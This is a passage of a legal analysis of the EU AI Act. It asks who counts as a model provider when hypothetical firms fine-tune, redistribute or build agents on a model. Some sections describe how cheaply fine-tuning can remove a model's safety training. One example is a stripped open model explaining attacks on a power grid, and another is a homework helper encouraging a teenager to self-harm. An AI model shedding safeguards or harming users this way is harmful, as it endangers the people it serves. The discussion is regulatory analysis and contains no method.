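The rule also leaves a small gap just below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose Alder trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Birch added 2.1 × 10^24. The total of 1.01 × 10^25 is enough for the presumption of systemic risk, but Birch used only 26% of Alder's compute. Going by the indicator, Birch is not the provider and does not have to notify, and Alder's model is still below the threshold.

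### What Birch would owe above the limit

If Birch did become a provider, it would have to document only its change to the model. It would add to Alder's documents a description of what it did and where the new data came from. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content would also cover only the new data. If Birch were based outside the EU, it would generally need a representative there too.

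Birch would have many more duties if Alder's model had systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so Birch would have to notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The guidelines limit the documentation and copyright duties to Birch's change, but set no such limit on the systemic-risk duties. Birch would probably have to assess the whole model, including parts of its training that only Alder understands.

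Birch could contest the classification when it notified the Commission. Its best argument might be that so much medical training had made the model worse at everything else, and that it no longer matched the most advanced models.

### Why the Commission set the limit so high

The European Commission's main practical aim is to let companies build on existing models without heavy paperwork. According to its FAQ, those who modify a model become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". A firm that spends $240 on computing could hardly afford the tests that Alder has to run. The idea underlying the guidelines comes from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

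The Commission also thinks a modification above the limit can change a model's systemic risk in ways that Alder, as the original provider, could not reasonably have anticipated. Somebody else then has to assess the risk, and the modifier is the obvious candidate. A change that large will also have used a lot of new data, which is why the copyright duties also apply to the modifier.

The Commission made the limit relative so that it would treat models of different sizes equally, since the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a bigger model. Under a fixed limit of 10^22 FLOP, a company could train a 400-billion-parameter model on only about 4 billion tokens, but a 4-billion-parameter model on about 400 billion. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the limit today and expects more to do so as companies spend more on them.

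### Changes in risk below the limit

The rule's weakness is that a model's risk can change with far less compute. Qi and colleagues found that one pass through everyday instruction data could weaken safety training. Deliberately removing it need not take much compute either. Ansari found that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, although controls outside it, such as a hosting platform's monitoring, can remain.

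Capabilities can also change below the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos found a small but measurable gain in performance once fine-tuning used 14.4% of the original compute, less than half the Commission's figure. Because the limit rises with the size of the original training run, Birch could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Alder's model without exceeding it. Under the Act, a new model trained from scratch with that much compute would be presumed to have systemic risk.

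In principle, the Commission could still call Birch a provider after a light modification. The test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indicator of that. If Birch removed the safety training from a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, it would arguably have changed the systemic risk a great deal.

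But the Commission has given little sign that it would use this argument. It expressly allows exceptions, in both directions, to its compute test for which models count as general-purpose. It states none for companies that modify models, and its FAQ treats the one-third figure as the condition itself. A company that relied on the published figure would have a good defence against a fine.

A stronger defence of the rule is that it leaves Alder partly responsible for small modifications. Saying that Alder can't foresee the effects of very large changes implies that it can foresee the effects of ordinary ones. Researchers now know that fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so Alder should test how easily this happens before it releases the model.

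This works for effects that are common to many modifications. It works less well when the damage comes from something in Birch's data that Alder has never seen, such as reckless advice about doses. Alder then has a duty to anticipate a problem that Birch could find much more easily by testing the finished model.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* proposes dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under these principles, those who train a model would be responsible for transparency and safety, and those who adapt it would manage the risks of their particular use. If Birch did nothing, it would fall short under all four principles, because it chooses the data, can expect some loss of safety, earns money from the result and can test it.

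Birch could reasonably be required to repeat a standard set of safety tests after fine-tuning and tell its customers what got worse. This would cost far less than meeting a provider's full duties. However, Ansari reports that Williams and colleagues regard downstream developers as an essential part of the chain, but want voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers to come before direct regulation of downstream developers.

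### Open weights that nobody can recall

If Alder publishes its weights, anyone, including Birch, can modify a copy without telling Alder. The Act encourages open release by exempting some providers from documenting the model for authorities and downstream companies, and from appointing an EU representative. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the data.

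The exemption covers only some of the models people call "open". To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model freely, and the developer can't make money from access to it.

| Terms of release | Compatible with the exemption? |
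|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Modified versions must carry the same licence | Yes |
| Narrow, proportionate bans on uses that endanger public safety | Yes |
| Optional paid support | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| A separate licence for products with very many users | No |
| Access only through the developer's own website, which shows advertisements | No |

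Models with systemic risk can't use the exemption at all, so Alder would owe every duty for its 400-billion-parameter model.

Suppose Alder publishes the weights, and a researcher then shows that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning makes the model explain how to attack a power grid. Alder can release a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous answers will keep the old one. Alder therefore has to do most of its safety work before release, and it should test the model on the assumption that somebody will remove the safeguards.

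Someone who removes a model's safeguards may have no obligations as a model provider. Birch would be far below the one-third limit if it uploaded a version without them. A hobbyist who did the same might not count as a provider anyway, because the definition requires supply in the course of a commercial activity.

For models without systemic risk, the exemption and the one-third rule together can leave Cedar with very little information. Alder doesn't have to write documents for downstream companies because its model is open, and Birch doesn't have to document its changes because they are small. Cedar can read what Alder published about the original model, but nobody has to tell it what Birch changed.

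From 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, and others that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies however little compute a company uses, so if Birch offered an image generator from which it had removed those safeguards, it could breach the ban even if its fine-tuning had used almost no compute. The amendment also recognises that an open release affects which corrections a provider can reasonably make later.

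### A developer that keeps its model out of Europe

A company can also bring a model into the EU without changing it. Suppose Alder supplies its model to Cedar in Canada, and Cedar sells an app containing the model in France. The Commission's starting point is that Alder is the provider, even though Alder sold nothing in Europe. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rules by supplying their models outside the EU.

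Alder can shift a provider's duties to Cedar by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market, both for direct use of the model and for other companies' products. Cedar's position would then be worse than Birch's. A modifier above the one-third limit documents only its own changes, but Cedar has made none, so its duties would cover the whole model. If the model had systemic risk, Cedar would also have to evaluate the model and protect its weights, which it could hardly do with only an API connection.

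The rule probably deters companies from using Alder's model in Europe. A careful company in Cedar's position would choose another model, and European authorities could act against a careless one even if they couldn't act against Alder. That is reasonable if Alder really means to stay out of Europe, but less so if it writes the exclusion into its terms while knowingly serving European customers. The Commission doesn't say how much Alder must do to enforce the exclusion, though it would be hard to call one "clear and unequivocal" if Alder ignored it.

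A downloadable model's licence isn't free and open-source under the guidelines if it bars use in Europe, because that restricts use. Alder wouldn't need the open-source exemption, because it stayed off the EU market, but a European company that built the model into a product anyway couldn't rely on the exemption.

### An agent built by another company

Suppose a company called Dogwood connects Alder's model to a web browser, a memory and a payment service, and sells the result as an agent that runs errands. Dogwood does no training, so it uses no training compute to make the change. Yet Ansari argues that surrounding software like this can turn a fairly modest model into a powerful agent, with as much of the capability in the software as in the model.

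The better reading is that Dogwood has built an AI system, because it left Alder's model itself unchanged. Dogwood's agent might still be much more capable than the model was on its own, which sounds like the significant change that the Commission's test describes. On this reading, Dogwood's duties depend on what it sells the system for, and they are light if running errands isn't a high-risk use.

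The Code of Practice requires Alder to test its model with suitable tools, but Alder can't try every combination its customers might invent. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) concludes that agents don't fit neatly into either the high-risk or the general-purpose model category, and that much of their risk comes from deployment choices.

CERRE also argues that the law shouldn't favour one way of organising the value chain over another without a clear reason. Agents are a good test of that principle. If Alder built the same agent itself, it would have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and would also be responsible for the finished system. When Dogwood builds the agent, its customers get the same product, but Dogwood has no duty to assess systemic risk. Alder's better knowledge of the model justifies some of this difference, though Dogwood knows more about the tools.

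The 2026 amendments mention agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, where it appears among "other emerging AI technologies".

### Rules for the finished product

When no downstream company counts as the model's provider, most of the protection has to come from the rules for high-risk systems, which apply however little compute a company used. If Cedar sells recruitment software, it must follow these rules whether it built on Alder's model or Birch's version. But the 2026 amendments postponed the rules, in some cases until August 2028.

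A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether putting a new version of Alder's model behind the same app would count as a change in the app's design. If it doesn't, the new version could introduce faults into an older app without bringing the app under the rules.

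The amendments also spell out what the original company owes when somebody else turns its product into a high-risk system. Suppose Cedar sells an app that tells patients which hospital department to visit, and a hospital group alters it to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. The hospital group becomes the provider of the altered system. Cedar must cooperate closely with it, which includes:

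- handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance;
- disclosing known limitations and ways in which the app fails;
- giving the hospital group technical access for testing.

A breach can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq.

This would be useful, but the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Cedar can do that with one sentence in its terms, and many companies presumably will, since they lose nothing by it. The sentence would at least warn the hospital group that it can't count on Cedar's help.

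The duty also applies to the first provider of an AI system, not of a model, so Alder would owe it to a company that altered Alder's chatbot, but not to Birch when Birch fine-tunes the model. Under a separate rule for suppliers, if Cedar builds Alder's model into a high-risk system, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help Cedar needs to comply.

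That rule has no similar opt-out, and it covers general-purpose models even when they are free and open-source. It is hard to see how it will work for open models, because a company that downloads free weights may never have spoken to the developer. The developer could perhaps put standard terms in the licence, but those would help less than an agreement about a particular product.

The amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains both rules, so neither applies yet. The Commission can limit them for products such as medical devices, where other EU safety laws offer equal protection.

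### Which authority is responsible

The amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems that a general-purpose model's provider, or another company in the same group, builds on that model. If Alder sells an agent based on its own model, the AI Office can examine both together, inspect Alder's premises in the EU and impose fines. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

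National authorities remain responsible for Dogwood's agent, Cedar's app and some systems that Alder builds itself. Those Alder systems include ones for medical devices and other regulated products, ones for critical infrastructure, and certain ones for police, border control, banks and courts. If a national authority suspects that a system the AI Office supervises breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

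A fault in a modified model can therefore involve two authorities. If Cedar's app, built on Birch's version, gives a dangerous answer, the national authority can examine the app, but only the Commission can enforce the model rules against Alder. Neither authority has an obvious model provider to question about Birch's fine-tuning.

### Accountability for harm after release

In a paper cited by Ansari, Kontosis argues that the Act's focus on models leaves accountability for harm after deployment "substantially unresolved". The claim is too strong for high-risk products, at least once their rules apply, because the Act then names a provider and gives it detailed duties. It is much more convincing for ordinary products.

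Suppose Birch's fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training, and Dogwood builds the result into a homework helper that the Act doesn't class as high-risk. The helper then encourages a teenager to harm himself. Alder may have tested its model properly and warned that fine-tuning could weaken its safety training. Birch used far too little compute to count as a provider, and Dogwood had no duty to run the test that would have revealed the problem. Each company could have done more, yet possibly none of them broke the Act's rules on models or high-risk systems.

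The question of who must test a model is also separate from who must pay for the harm. The Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. The one-third limit therefore shouldn't decide whether the teenager's family can claim compensation from Birch. The family would have to rely on other laws, and a court could find a company careless even if the AI Act imposed no duties on it.
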